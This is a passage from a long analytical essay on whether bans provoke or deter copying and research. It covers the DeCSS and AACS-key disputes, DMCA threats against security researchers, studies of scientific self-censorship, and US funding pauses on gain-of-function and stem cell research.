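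After a trial that summer, Kaplan ruled for the studios on 17 August and banned Corley's magazine from posting DeCSS or linking to it. He thought the ban on links would matter most for foreign sites that the studios could not easily sue in America. To limit the chilling effect on other publishers, he held that a link is unlawful only if the person responsible knows what is on the other site, knows that offering it is illegal, and links in order to spread it. The magazine then removed the hyperlinks but printed more than 200 addresses as plain text, which readers could paste into a browser. According to Salon's *A bug in the legal code?* (2000), nine months of litigation had gained the studios a delay of about two seconds.

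The defendants had also argued that an injunction was pointless because DeCSS was already widely available. Kaplan admitted that this troubled him, but he reasoned that accepting the argument would let anyone facing an injunction escape it by first persuading enough other people to break the law. The federal appeals court upheld his decision in the case, by then called *Universal v. Corley*, on 28 November 2001 and later refused a rehearing, according to the Berkman Center's *Open DVD*.

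In California, DVD CCA sued dozens of website operators on 27 December 1999 for misusing a trade secret, the master key inside DeCSS. One of them, Andrew Bunner, said he had posted the program so that Linux users could watch DVDs and other programmers could improve it. In January 2000 the trial judge banned posting the program but refused to ban links to it. The appeal court lifted the injunction in November 2001, holding that it was a prior restraint on "pure speech". In *DVD Copy Control v. Bunner* (2003), the Supreme Court of California reversed that decision. It held that the injunction was compatible with free speech provided the program actually revealed a trade secret, and sent the case back to the appeal court to examine whether it did.

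In January 2004 DVD CCA tried to drop the suit, saying it was pursuing other strategies against piracy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *DVD Group Drops Lawsuit*. Pinsent Masons' *Ban on posting of DVD cracking code overturned* reports that the appeal court refused to allow this and ruled for Bunner in February. Fineman's *Cases of Note* (2004) explains that the judges found so many people had downloaded DeCSS before the suit began that it might no longer have been a secret.

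The two cases therefore gave people different incentives to copy the program. Enough copying could destroy the industry's trade-secret claim, but the number of other copies was no defence under the DMCA as Kaplan applied it.

### Counting the copies

Nobody counted DeCSS sites by the same method before and after the injunctions. The available figures come from the parties, the courts and the press. Quimbee's *DVD Copy Control Association, Inc. v. Bunner* gives the earliest figure, at least 118 websites in 11 states and 11 countries. The latest is in *Declaration of David S. Touretzky in Support of Motion for Summary Judgement* (2001). Touretzky, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who supported the defendants, searched Google for the file name of css-auth, a similar decryption program for Linux.

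| Date | Count | What it measures | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the January 2000 injunction | at least 118 | Websites | Quimbee |
| July 2000 | nearly 500 | Links on the magazine's list | Kaplan |
| September 2000 | more than 200 | Addresses on its plain-text list | Salon |
| September 2001 | 399 | Distinct search results for css-auth | Touretzky |

The rise from 118 to nearly 500 may not be evidence of backfire, because the second figure comes from a list of links that a magazine was actively collecting. The list may include sites that already had the program in 1999 but that the industry's investigators had missed. The fall to 200 also doesn't show that 300 sites gave up.

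Touretzky checked 28 of his 399 search results, in two batches, and found a copy of the program on 15 of the sites. If the same share held for all 399, there would have been about 210 copies, though search results are hardly a random sample. He drew the more modest and better supported conclusion that anyone who looked for the program could find it in seconds.

A more consistent comparison, however, shows that the number of web pages offering DeCSS fell over 26 months that spanned the New York lawsuit, as did the number linking to it. Only seven sites kept their copies up throughout. More sites posted versions of the code that no computer could run, and many carried political statements. The program was still easy to get, but over the long run the ban appears to have deterred more people from posting working copies than it provoked. It also seems to have changed what the remaining protesters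 posted.

### Touretzky's gallery

Touretzky is one of the clearest examples of someone the ban provoked. He first heard of the case in December 1999 and posted a copy of css-auth later that month. He declared that the litigation had created interest in CSS among academics who, like him, had "no desire to watch DVD movies". Without the lawsuit, he would presumably not have taken up the subject.

In March 2000 he opened an online "Gallery of CSS Descramblers". It began with the original source code, a line-by-line translation into plain English, and a version in an invented programming language that no computer could yet run. After he testified at the New York trial in July, other people sent him more versions. One contributor sang the English description with guitar and drums. Another hid the code in a picture of Jack Valenti, the president of the Motion Picture Association of America (MPAA),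 and a third explained the algorithm in a haiku of 456 stanzas. Two MIT students reduced the decryption algorithm to seven lines of Perl code, and a British computer scientist found ways to write short programs like this as prime numbers.

Touretzky used the gallery to argue that the court could not ban the code without also banning descriptions of it, since both conveyed the same idea. Kaplan found the demonstration convincing, but Touretzky conceded on the stand that it showed only that the injunction was either too broad or too narrow. Kaplan could have accepted the equivalence and either allowed the code or banned the haiku. He did neither, because the studios had not asked for a wider ban. He agreed that code is expressive, a point already familiar from the encryption disputes, but held that the government may regulate it because it also makes computers do things.

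Much of the gallery did little to help anyone copy a film. Charles Sims, the studios' lawyer, said in Sound & Vision's *Hackers Get Creative in Distributing DeCSS Code* that companies would not spend money pursuing such works. According to a press report copied in Tech Insider's *Movie Industry Frowns on Professor's Software Gallery*, the MPAA's anti-piracy division nevertheless demanded in early 2001 that Touretzky's internet provider remove the gallery. Touretzky refused. By then the gallery also contained working source code and links to decryption software, so it served both a symbolic and a practical purpose.

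The original programs were becoming less useful anyway. DeCSS and css-auth both relied on a master key taken from Xing's software player, and the studios stopped using that key on new discs. Newer programs did not need a master key. Frank Stevenson, a Norwegian programmer, had shown that the cipher was so weak that an ordinary computer could find a film's own key in less than a minute. By 2001, people who wanted to copy films had better tools, so those who still posted DeCSS were presumably doing it more to make a point than to help people copy films.

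The lawsuit also brought CSS into university teaching. Carnegie Mellon's operating systems course added a lecture on it, and MIT held a two-session seminar. A regulator who wanted fewer people to understand CSS would have to count this teaching against the ban, even though no student needed to break the law.

### What the studios kept

The studios did better against companies. Touretzky predicted in his interview with Salon that if Kaplan's ruling stood, Linux DVD players would stay underground and nobody would be able to buy a Dell computer with one installed. Free players that decrypt DVDs survived, and one from a French student project called VideoLAN became very popular. But anyone who wanted to sell an unlicensed product in American shops could be found and sued, and had a great deal to lose.

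Film studios sued 321 Studios, a company near St. Louis that sold DVD-copying software, under the DMCA. A federal judge ordered it to stop selling the software in early 2004, and it closed a few months later. RealNetworks, a larger company, asked a court in 2008 to declare its own DVD product lawful. In *RealNetworks, Inc. v. DVD Copy Control Ass'n* (2009), Judge Marilyn Patel blocked the product's sale, and RealNetworks abandoned it the following year. Keeping decryption out of ordinary consumer products may have mattered more to the studios than removing every copy of DeCSS from hobbyists' websites.

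### The number on Digg

Much the same thing happened in 2007, but much faster. The next generation of discs, HD DVD and Blu-ray, used an encryption system called AACS. In February a member of an online forum published a key that helped to decrypt them, a number 32 digits long in hexadecimal. In April the body that licensed AACS sent letters demanding that websites remove the key, and for about two weeks few people noticed.

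Then on 1 May the news site Digg, whose users voted on which links should reach its front page, began deleting posts that contained the number. Users reposted it faster than the staff could remove it, until it filled the front page. That evening co-founder Kevin Rose gave up and put the number in the title of his own blog post. According to press reports, Google returned 9,410 results for the number on the afternoon of 1 May and nearly 300,000 the next morning. By the end of the week the BBC reported almost 700,000.

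Google's totals are rough estimates, and one website can account for thousands of pages. Still, a rise that large within a day of the deletions is much better evidence of backfire than anything in the DeCSS record. The number had been public for over two months, so its publication cannot explain the timing of the rise. Most people who repeated the number had no use for it, since decrypting a disc also required suitable software and a drive that few households owned. They were objecting to the idea that somebody could own a number, or to Digg's censorship of its users.

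The episode did less damage to AACS than the search results suggest, because the licensing body changed the key for future discs. Somebody extracted the new key before those discs reached the shops, but that was a failure of the encryption and would probably have happened without the revolt on Digg.

### When blocking draws a crowd

The best quasi-experimental evidence on whether censorship backfires comes from China. In *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information*, Hobbs and Roberts (2018) studied the government's block on Instagram in September 2014, during the protests in Hong Kong. The block affected everyone in mainland China at once, whatever their politics, so Hobbs and Roberts compared people's online behaviour just before and just after it. They used data on millions of individual actions, including posts on Instagram and Twitter, as well as app rankings and Wikipedia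 page visits.

Millions of users acquired virtual private networks (VPNs) to get round the block, which had cut them off from photographs of food and holidays. One VPN app rose from outside the thousand most downloaded iPhone apps in China to sixth place almost overnight. The VPNs also let people reach more sensitive sites that the government had blocked for years. Many of the new users joined Twitter and Facebook. They had shown little interest in politics before, but some began to follow Chinese activists and read banned political pages.

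The protests gave people a separate reason to look for uncensored news, but they don't easily explain why demand for VPNs jumped at the moment of the block. The block also worked on everyone who didn't bother to get Instagram back. Hobbs and Roberts claim only that access to information increased for a substantial subset of the population. Most of these people had simply lost something they used every day, so getting it back was closer to persistence than to defiance.

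Censorship seems to provoke much less defiance when it doesn't take away something people are used to having. Chen and Yang (2019), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, gave university students in Beijing free software for reaching blocked sites. Nearly half never used it, and students sought out politically sensitive news only when the researchers also encouraged them, for instance with rewards for reading it. Unlike the Instagram users, who lost access overnight, these students had grown up without the blocked sites.

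The DVD and Digg cases had two other features in common. The banned text was short enough to print on a T-shirt, so protesters could copy it in seconds. The weights of a large AI model are also easy to duplicate, but they are much too big to print. The protesters also already had a principle to defend, whether free speech, the right to tinker or the right to play a film they had bought. Neither feature was present in the Instagram case, so people can get round a ban without a short text or a claim of rights. These features probably matter more for turning private evasion into public copying.

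The same text could also provoke very different reactions, depending on how many people saw its removal. After the first letters about DeCSS in November 1999, a considerable share of the copies disappeared, although the letters concerned the same program as the later lawsuits. The letters about the AACS key caused no revolt until Digg started deleting posts in front of its users. Lawsuits attract attention, and DVD CCA added to it by listing many DeCSS sites in its own court filings, as the Berkman Center's *DeCSS* noted.

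Any one person usually faced little risk, because the studios could not sue all of the hundreds of sites that had copied DeCSS, and most Digg users were anonymous. People the industry singled out were more cautious. According to the California Court of Appeal's *CA Appellate Decision Overturning DeCSS Injunction in DVDCCA v. Bunner* (2001), a lawyer for DVD CCA declared that Bunner phoned as soon as he received the complaint and said he would take down his website. Even Corley removed the program when the court ordered him to. Scientists who publish under their own names, from an employer's address, are in a position closer to Bunner's than to an anonymous Digg user's.

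## How bans silence researchers

The law behind the DeCSS lawsuits had a very different effect on professional security researchers, some of whom withheld their work. In April 2001 a team led by Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, withdrew a finished paper after the record industry threatened to sue. In July, federal agents in Las Vegas arrested Dmitry Sklyarov, a Russian programmer who had just spoken at a conference there. In August Niels Ferguson, a Dutch cryptographer, announced that he would not publish his latest results, although nobody had threatened him.

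### Felten, Sklyarov and Ferguson

In September 2000 the Secure Digital Music Initiative (SDMI), a group of record and technology companies, challenged the public to defeat several technologies for controlling music copying. Some were watermarks, patterns hidden in a recording that carry instructions for the player. Felten's team took up the challenge and defeated them, and a specialist workshop accepted the team's paper for the following April, according to EFF's *Frequently Asked Questions about Felten & USENIX v. RIAA Legal Case*. Felten sent a copy to Verance, which made one of the watermarks, and within a week Verance threatened him.

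Matthew Oppenheim, an executive at the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA), followed with the *RIAA/SDMI Legal Threat Letter (April 9, 2001)*. He accepted that Felten did not intend to break the law, but warned of action under the DMCA and urged him to withdraw the paper and make sure that the workshop's copies were destroyed. He sent copies to Princeton's general counsel, Felten's head of department and the commanding officer of the naval laboratory where the workshop's programme chair worked. In a statement to the workshop on the day of the cancelled talk, Felten (2001) called litigation "costly, time-consuming, and uncertain, regardless of the merits".

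The team stayed silent for less than four months. In June it sued the industry and the US attorney general, asking a court to declare that it could publish. The industry then promised not to sue over this paper, and one of Felten's co-authors presented it in August. IT World Canada reported that Felten called this only a partial victory, because the promise did not cover anything else the team might write. A federal court dismissed the suit in November and the team did not appeal, so other researchers had no ruling to rely on. According to EFF, the team cited assurances from the government and the industry that neither would repeat the threats.

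Sklyarov had more to fear. His employer, ElcomSoft, sold a program that removed restrictions from Adobe's electronic books. According to EFF, he spent three weeks in jail, then had to stay in northern California on bail, and faced up to 25 years in prison. In December 2001 prosecutors let him go home and agreed to drop the charges in return for his testimony in the case against ElcomSoft. A year later a jury acquitted the company on all counts (EFF, *Jury Acquits Elcomsoft in eBook Copyright Case*, 2002). The foreman said the jurors found the law confusing, according to Out-Law News.

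Sklyarov continued his career after the arrest. In 2011 he gave a talk, *Forging Canon Original Decision Data*, on how to defeat a system that news agencies used to check whether photographs were genuine. ElcomSoft was more cautious about the program itself, which it had stopped selling within five days of learning that it might violate American law, after 25 sales.

Ferguson had found a serious flaw in HDCP, Intel's system for encrypting video on its way from a player to a screen. He estimated that an experienced person with four computers and 50 HDCP displays could recover the system's master key in about two weeks. He had planned to submit a paper to a workshop in Philadelphia that November. *Declaration of Neils Ferguson* (2001), which he wrote for Felten's lawsuit, quotes his email to the organisers, in which he said he was "very angry" and felt "violated, helpless, and out of control".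 He would have scored very high on a reactance questionnaire, but he told the organisers he would not submit the paper.

An American lawyer had advised Ferguson that he could face prosecution even if he published in the Netherlands. He could have avoided the danger by never visiting the United States again, but that would have cut him off from family, friends and many of the conferences in his field. Ferguson wrote in *Censorship in action* (2001) that Intel had not threatened him, but what had happened to Felten and Sklyarov was enough to deter him. He withheld only the method of attack, and publicly disclosed that HDCP was fatally flawed and roughly what an attack would require.

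Other people soon made the method public. Scott Crosby and four colleagues presented a similar attack on HDCP at the workshop Ferguson had avoided. Ferguson had also predicted that somebody would one day post the master key online, and somebody did so anonymously in September 2010, as CITP's *Understanding the HDCP Master Key Leak* describes. Intel confirmed that the key worked, according to a forum post, *HDCP master key is valid, encryption is now "only token protection"* (2010).

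### Exemptions for security research

The DMCA's exception for encryption research did little to protect Felten's team, partly because it did not cover tools for defeating copy controls. The law also lets the Librarian of Congress exempt certain kinds of work from the ban on bypassing access controls after a review held every three years. The first review, in 2000, produced two narrow exemptions. Neither was for security research, although many cryptographers had asked the Copyright Office for help.

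In 2005 J. Alex Halderman, one of Felten's graduate students, found that copy-protection software on Sony BMG's music CDs left buyers' computers open to attack. He delayed publishing for several weeks while he consulted lawyers, which left customers at risk. He and Felten then asked for an exemption, and in 2006 the Librarian allowed researchers to investigate security flaws of this kind on CDs. A similar exemption for video games followed in 2010.

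The first broad DMCA exemption for good-faith security research came in 2015. It covered consumer devices, cars and some medical devices, though researchers had to wait a year before they could use most of it. The 2018 review removed the limits on the type of device. Until 2021 the exemption also applied only if the research broke no other law, so a minor breach of another law could make a researcher liable under the DMCA as well. The 2021 review dropped that condition, so a researcher who breaks another law can still be liable under that law but keeps the exemption.

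These changes greatly reduced the legal risk of taking a product apart. They protected publication less, because an exemption covers bypassing a lock but leaves the ban on distributing tools in place. In 2001 the record industry complained that Felten's paper itself amounted to such a tool. Today's exemption would not clearly have protected him against that claim.

### Studies of scientists under pressure

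Security researchers who go to court are unusual, so their cases are weak evidence of how often scientists avoid a subject. Joanna Kempner, Clifford Perlis and Jon Merz interviewed 41 American academics in fields from microbiology to sociology for "Forbidden Knowledge", published in *Science* in 2005. Half felt constrained by formal limits, and even more by informal ones, according to CBS News' *Scientific Method*. HealthDay's *Scientists Shy Away From Controversial Research* (2005) reports that 42 percent said their own work had been targeted for censure.

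A longer analysis of the interviews, Kempner, Merz and Bosk's *Forbidden Knowledge* (2011), found that researchers most often held back because they merely expected trouble, and that 39 percent said they or a colleague had dropped or withheld research that contradicted their discipline's accepted views. The team approached 95 people at highly ranked universities to get 41 interviews, and only one was a computer scientist, so the percentages are a weak guide to how programmers behave.

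Kempner's next study, *The Chilling Effect* (2008), looked at scientists who had all come under the same attack. In 2003 a congressman tried to cancel five grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), four of them for research on sexual behaviour, and lost by two votes. A congressional staffer later mistakenly sent the NIH a lobbying group's list of more than 250 grants held by 157 researchers. The NIH reviewed and defended them all, and nobody lost any money. Two to three years later, Kempner surveyed all 162 people whose grants had come under attack, and 82 replied.

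| Reported response to the controversy | Share of the 82 |
|---|---|
| Removed potentially controversial words from grant applications | 51% |
| Became more likely to seek money outside the NIH | 25% |
| Dropped studies or did not renew them | 17% |
| Reframed studies to make them less sensitive | 7% |
| Changed jobs, left the country or left academic research | 5% |
| Became more committed to the research | about 10% |

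Most of those who changed their wording carried on with the same work. "I do not study sex workers, I study 'women at risk'," one wrote. The 17 percent who dropped studies are a bigger loss. The researchers who became more committed come closest to defiance, and some considered it an honour to be on the list. But they were already doing the research, so the attack did not prompt them to start it, and they too toned down their applications.

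The study had no comparison group, and Kempner did not claim to have shown that the controversy caused the changes. Half of the people she approached did not reply. Three declined explicitly because they feared someone might subpoena their answers, while eight were enthusiastic about taking part, so the sample could be biased in either direction. Cox (2008), in *'Chilling Effect'*, reported that an NIH official and the Guttmacher Institute, which studies reproductive health, had seen little change.

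Publication records don't depend on people's memories. Using them, Rohner and colleagues found that the share of economists' papers containing flagged words fell by 2.5 percentage points. This is far below Kempner's 51 percent, but the two figures measure different things. Kempner asked people whom critics had singled out whether they had ever removed a word from an application, while Rohner and colleagues studied the papers of economists in general, most of whom nobody had attacked.

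Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues (2010), in *Effects of the USA PATRIOT act and the 2002 bioterrorism preparedness act*, also used publication records. The two laws imposed security checks and detailed record-keeping on laboratories that held certain dangerous pathogens. Dias and colleagues compared research on anthrax and Ebola before and after 2002 with research on *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common bacterium that the laws did not regulate. The regulated fields had more papers and more authors after 2002, and new authors arrived faster. But this growth hid a rise in the rate at which authors left, which did not happen in the *Klebsiella* field.

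The largest change was in cost. According to the study's leader in Grant's *Biosecurity laws hobble research*, $1 million of American funding corresponded to about 17 papers on anthrax before 2002 and 3 afterwards, a rise from about $59,000 to $333,000 per paper. For Ebola, the number of papers per $1 million fell from 14 to 6, according to Scientific American's *Post-Patriot Act Pathogen Research*. Scientists complained of paperwork and of money diverted to guards and security cameras. An army virologist said that in 1998 she had waited about a month for clearance to enter a laboratory of the highest security level, but that new staff now waited six to nine months to enter the lower-level laboratory where they would train for it.

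Regulation may not explain the whole increase. Government spending on these pathogens rose sharply in the same years, and new money pays for buildings and equipment long before it produces papers. Spending on *Klebsiella* presumably did not rise in the same way, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of regulation and funding. The results on foreign partnerships suggest a chilling effect more strongly. Joint work with scientists abroad grew for Ebola but shrank for the less dangerous part of anthrax research, which did not involve live, virulent bacteria.

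### Why researchers avoid lawful work

A scientist choosing between projects has to consider how bad the worst outcome would be as well as how likely it is. Let V be the value to her of a legally risky project and S the value of her best safe alternative. If p is the chance of a lawsuit or prosecution and L is what it would cost her, she should take the risk only if

V − S > pL

Suppose a risky paper is worth $10,000 to a researcher's career, a safe one is worth $9,000, and a lawsuit would cost her $200,000. She should switch to the safe paper as soon as the chance of a lawsuit exceeds 0.5 percent. If she had no alternative project, she could accept a risk of up to 5 percent. Most scientists have more ideas than time, so they lose little by changing topic, and a small legal risk can be enough to make them switch.

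A ban can silence many researchers even if few are punished. *Prosocial motives underlie scientific censorship by scientists*, a 2023 review, cites a survey in which 4 to 11 percent of US faculty had been disciplined or threatened with discipline over teaching or research. In the 2011 analysis, Kempner and colleagues describe how scientists learn the limits of acceptable research from cautionary tales about other people's careers. One researcher had run an anonymous survey in which some people with HIV reported unsafe sex, and an activist accused him of "murderous behavior" for not identifying them. The university and the police supported him, but he became more cautious about what he asked.

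A criminal charge can have a similar effect on people who work with pathogens. Popular Science's *Will Terror Laws Give Science a Chill?* describes the case of Tomas Foral, a graduate student at the University of Connecticut who kept some old anthrax specimens when he cleared out a freezer. Prosecutors charged him under the Patriot Act, though his supervisors said that students learned to save such material. A scientist who reads about Foral may well decide to study something she couldn't be charged for possessing.

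Vague rules silence more research, because researchers who can't tell what is illegal also have to avoid work that may be legal. Ferguson's lawyer could tell him only that he might be sued or prosecuted. Another declaration from Felten's lawsuit, published by EFF, described considerable uncertainty among security researchers and professional associations about their liability. ACM (2001), the main professional body for computer scientists, worried that conferences would leave the United States.

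Publishing a paper also requires many people to agree. Felten's team had nine members, and the industry threatened their employers and the workshop's organisers as well. If each of the nine were independently 90 percent likely to accept the risk, all nine would accept it only 39 percent of the time. That figure leaves out university lawyers, who have reason to be careful because a university gains little from one more publication and could lose a lot of money in a lawsuit. The most cautious member of the group therefore decides for everyone, which is the reverse of the unilateralist's curse, where the boldest member decides.

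An anonymous poster needs nobody's permission and is unlikely to be identified. The person who released the HDCP key had no co-authors to consult and no employer whom Intel could write to. But anonymity also removes the usual professional reward, so those who still publish will tend to act on principle, for fun or out of spite. The law may then suppress the more useful kind of disclosure, which, unlike posting a bare key, gives the manufacturer a chance to respond. Felten showed his paper to Verance before the workshop, and Ferguson wanted Intel to fix HDCP before it was in every television.

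The distinction between professionals and amateurs isn't absolute. David Touretzky posted his gallery of DVD-decryption code under his own name, but he didn't need the subject for his career. He was defending a principle, and no safer project would have done that as well.

### Harmful work and useful work

Some of the testimony about silence comes from people with a reason to exaggerate. Ferguson and ACM were supporting a lawsuit against the DMCA. But Ferguson did give up a publication, which he said would damage his reputation. Researchers might also blame a political attack for a change they would have made anyway, since they edit every application to suit the funder. Testimony can also understate silence, since nobody can list the projects they never thought of because the whole subject seemed closed. Kempner points out that scientists who remove revealing words from their applications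 make it harder to tell from public records whether funding for the subject has fallen.

Even an accurate count of abandoned projects would not show whether a ban was a mistake, because a ban on dangerous experiments is meant to make scientists avoid them. Many scientists accept that such limits can be legitimate. Of the academics interviewed for "Forbidden Knowledge", 56 percent agreed that society has the right to restrict what scientists study and how, although 90 percent opposed rejecting a sound paper because its results offended social norms.

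Scientists who withhold research may also misjudge the harm it would do. The psychologist Cory Clark told Undark's *The Threat of Self-Censorship in Science* (2023) that withholding research for fear of its consequences could be laudable, but that nobody knows whether the fears are accurate. Ferguson's silence kept the flaw in HDCP secret for less than a year, because Crosby's group described it at the same workshop. Silence about pathogens could itself be dangerous. *Pathogen Security* recounts a warning by Arturo Casadevall and David Relman that the American rules might hinder research on countermeasures and leave society more vulnerable to biological attack.

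One addiction researcher in the 2011 analysis believed that giving cocaine users vouchers for clean urine samples worked very well. No rule forbade him from studying the method, but he avoided it because he could imagine the headline in the local newspaper. A neuroscientist, by contrast, credited animal-rights activists with making scientists much more careful about which animals they used.

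## Funding pauses in pathogen and stem cell research

Some virologists have spent much of their careers under bans or the threat of them. Since 2012, scientists who alter dangerous viruses have observed a voluntary pause, lost federal funding for three years and gone through special reviews. Since July 2026, the US government has prohibited federal funding for much of this work. Many of the scientists protested, and some gave up lawful research because they feared trouble, but accounts of these controls describe hardly anyone breaking them in protest.

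The U.S. Government (2014) defined gain-of-function research as changing a biological agent in any way that gives it new or enhanced activity. Much of this research carries little risk. The dispute is about a small number of experiments that could make a virus with pandemic potential more deadly or more contagious.

### The researchers' own pause

In 2011 two laboratories announced that they had made H5N1 bird flu able to spread between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. Ron Fouchier led one at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin-Madison. An American advisory board first recommended publishing their papers with some details removed, then voted to publish both in full. One of its members, the virologist Michael Imperiale, found the public health argument for publication convincing. But Undark's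 *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* describes him at the airport afterwards, exhausted and wondering what would happen if something went wrong.

Meanwhile the flu researchers had voluntarily stopped the experiments, as molecular biologists did with recombinant DNA in the 1970s. They announced a 60-day halt in January 2012 and ended it a year later. Yandell reports in *Regulating Dangerous Research* that the US government issued new rules in February 2013 for work on H5N1 and certain other pathogens. The researchers had agreed to their own pause and could end it when they chose, so it is weak evidence of how they would respond to somebody else's order.

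### The funding pause of 2014

In the summer of 2014, several safety lapses at US government laboratories came to light. One may have exposed dozens of employees of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) to anthrax. Staff also found forgotten vials of smallpox virus in a storage room at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), and the CDC accidentally shipped a dangerous flu virus.

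That July about 20 people, most of them academics, met in Cambridge, Massachusetts, to discuss what should be done. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Harvard, helped organise the meeting. Some members of this Cambridge Working Group wanted to call for a moratorium, while others thought doing so would be too hostile to experiments. They agreed on a statement that stressed the need to assess risks and benefits, and hundreds of scientists signed it.

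Many virologists were offended. "You cannot tell scientists what to work on," said Vincent Racaniello of Columbia University on a microbiology podcast, where he announced a rival website called Scientists for Science. Its statement, which gathered hundreds of signatures, expressed confidence in existing safety standards and called for open debate. Another speaker on the podcast asked whether the Cambridge group was "McCarthy-like". This looks like reactance, and it came three months before the government paused anything. The anger was also directed at other scientists, some of whom worked on infectious diseases.

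On 17 October the government stopped new funding for work that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals, or more easily spread among them through the air. Work under federal contracts had to stop. For grant-funded work already under way, the pause was formally voluntary. The White House also asked researchers to stop such experiments until it had assessed the risks, which left many unsure how to proceed, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Suspends Risky Disease Research*. The pause lasted 38 months, although the government had expected its review to take 12.

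The researchers affected by the funding pause objected but stopped their experiments. Ralph Baric, a coronavirus specialist at the University of North Carolina, told a reporter that he needed ten seconds to see that the pause would affect most of his projects. He was trying to create a version of MERS that would make mice ill, so that scientists could use the mice to test vaccines and drugs. He argued that adapting the virus to mice made it safer for people, but the rule covered harm to any mammal. The NIH had asked him to stop, he said in the interview, published by WFDD, "and so we have stopped those experiments." He then applied for waivers and said he would follow guidelines he disagreed with if that allowed the research to continue.

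Kawaoka was less conciliatory. His field had already gone through one pause and then accepted new rules, and he told NPR (2014), "We will never be able to satisfy critics who call for 'zero risk.'" He nevertheless paused H5N1 studies that the government had already approved. Fouchier received stop-work orders in the Netherlands because American money had paid for his research. He asked the government to define more clearly which experiments were forbidden so that he could continue with the others, and did not apply for a waiver, according to KRCU's *NIH Allows Restart Of MERS Research That Had Been Questioned* (2014).

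Fouchier had a point about the definition. GBH's *Scientists Fight For Superbug Research As U.S. Pauses Funding* (2014) reports that Stacey Schultz-Cherry, a flu researcher at St. Jude Children's Research Hospital, told an official meeting that her stop-work order covered surveillance of flu viruses already in circulation. In November the U.S. Government explained that surveillance should generally continue.

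An agency head could exempt research urgently needed to protect public health or national security. The NIH had written to at least 14 institutions about 18 grants or contracts, according to the Congressional Research Service's *A Federal Pause in Potentially Risky Influenza Research*. By mid-December it had exempted five MERS studies in mice and two flu studies. Even Thomas Inglesby, a prominent critic of the bird flu experiments, thought it reasonable to let the coronavirus work go ahead. The NIH's director, Francis Collins, later put the total at 21 paused projects, 10 of which eventually received funding through exemptions, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*.

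These figures don't include work that stopped out of caution. Andrew Pekosz of Johns Hopkins told Undark that all his laboratory's seasonal flu work went on hold, although he wasn't proposing to create a new virus. Seema Lakdawala cut back her work with dangerous pathogens when she opened her own laboratory in 2015. Two years later, university safety officers brought the police to confiscate a shipment of weakened flu viruses that they believed were subject to special controls. The FBI phoned, and she hired a lawyer. The university eventually acknowledged that the viruses weren't dangerous. "I'm not putting myself out there," she said of more controversial experiments.

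### From special review to prohibition

The NIH lifted the pause in December 2017, and the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) replaced it with a special review for research expected to create or use enhanced pathogens that could cause a pandemic. CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance* lists some of the review's eight criteria. For example, outside experts had to find the research scientifically sound, and there could be no safer, equally effective way to answer the question. Fouchier hoped to resubmit his proposals. Kawaoka had spent the pause studying mutations without using live virus, and now planned to propose the next stage.

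A review can stop a project without a ban. One scientist, who spoke to Undark anonymously, applied in February 2022 for NIH funding to study mutations in the virus that causes COVID-19. A panel judged the proposal worth funding, but the NIH sent it for special review over the team's objections. The team spent hundreds of hours preparing documents without a template. In July 2024 the review committee rejected the proposal, partly because so much time had passed that the results might no longer be useful.

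By then the subject had become much more political, since many experts acknowledged that the pandemic might have begun with a laboratory accident in Wuhan. In early 2023 dozens of virologists published a commentary warning that congressional hearings could feed an anti-science movement. Felicia Goodrum, a lead author, said many of her colleagues had become reluctant to speak in public for fear of harassment. Virologists may therefore have objected more than they showed in public.

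In May 2024 the Biden administration extended special review to more kinds of experiments, although Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) described the new rules as narrower than a proposal from the year before. Lipsitch gave the policy an A minus and called it clearer and more specific than the old guidance, according to Zimmer and Mueller (2024) in the New York Times. Later that year a Senate committee approved a bill to let an independent board, appointed by the president, veto risky pathogen research that used federal money. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM), the field's main professional body, opposed the bill. Its director of federal affairs asked what the legislation would add while agencies were still implementing the White House rules.

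The 2024 policy was due to take effect in 2025, but in May of that year President Trump signed an executive order to suspend "dangerous" gain-of-function research and replace the policy. The NIH told everyone it funded to review their own projects, according to the University of Maine's summary of the notice. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health noted that several experts found the order vague and thought it could restrict low-risk studies. The Chinese news site Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) reports that the government suspended 40 projects in 2025, about half of them related to tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

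The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (20 July 2026) sets the current rules. It prohibits federal funding for research that meets two conditions. The research must seek, achieve or have a substantial risk of achieving at least one of seven outcomes, such as making a biological agent more harmful or more transmissible, or recreating an extinct one. It must also be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences". The policy classifies making mirror organisms as dangerous work. Purely computational research remains eligible for funding unless it involves certain foreign entities.

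Research that might meet the definition can receive federal money only if a new independent board reviews it and finds that it falls outside the definition. Scientists must declare in writing whether their proposals fall into either category. The NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps the suspended projects on hold until the agency sets its own requirements. One passage of the federal policy gives agencies 120 days to issue guidance and another gives them 180, so the deadline is in either November 2026 or January 2027.

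Lipsitch, who had wanted stricter controls for over a decade, criticized the policy's drafting, saying it could turn out to be anything from too permissive to too restrictive, as SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* reports. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, objected more fundamentally, saying the policy was meant to chill all research on infectious disease. ASM warned that it would weaken the country's ability to respond to outbreaks. ASM's chief strategy officer welcomed the attempt to raise standards abroad but would have preferred investment in safer facilities at home, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

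### The stem cell funding limits

Nobody has measured how much research the pathogen pauses prevented. The 2001 limits on research with human embryonic stem cells offer better evidence. President George W. Bush announced them on 9 August 2001 because extracting the cells destroys embryos. Federal money could pay for research only on some of the cell lines that existed by that date. The limits lasted until March 2009 (Vakili, McGahan and colleagues, 2015, *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*). As Furman and colleagues point out, the policy also provided the first federal funding for the field, though people often call it a ban.

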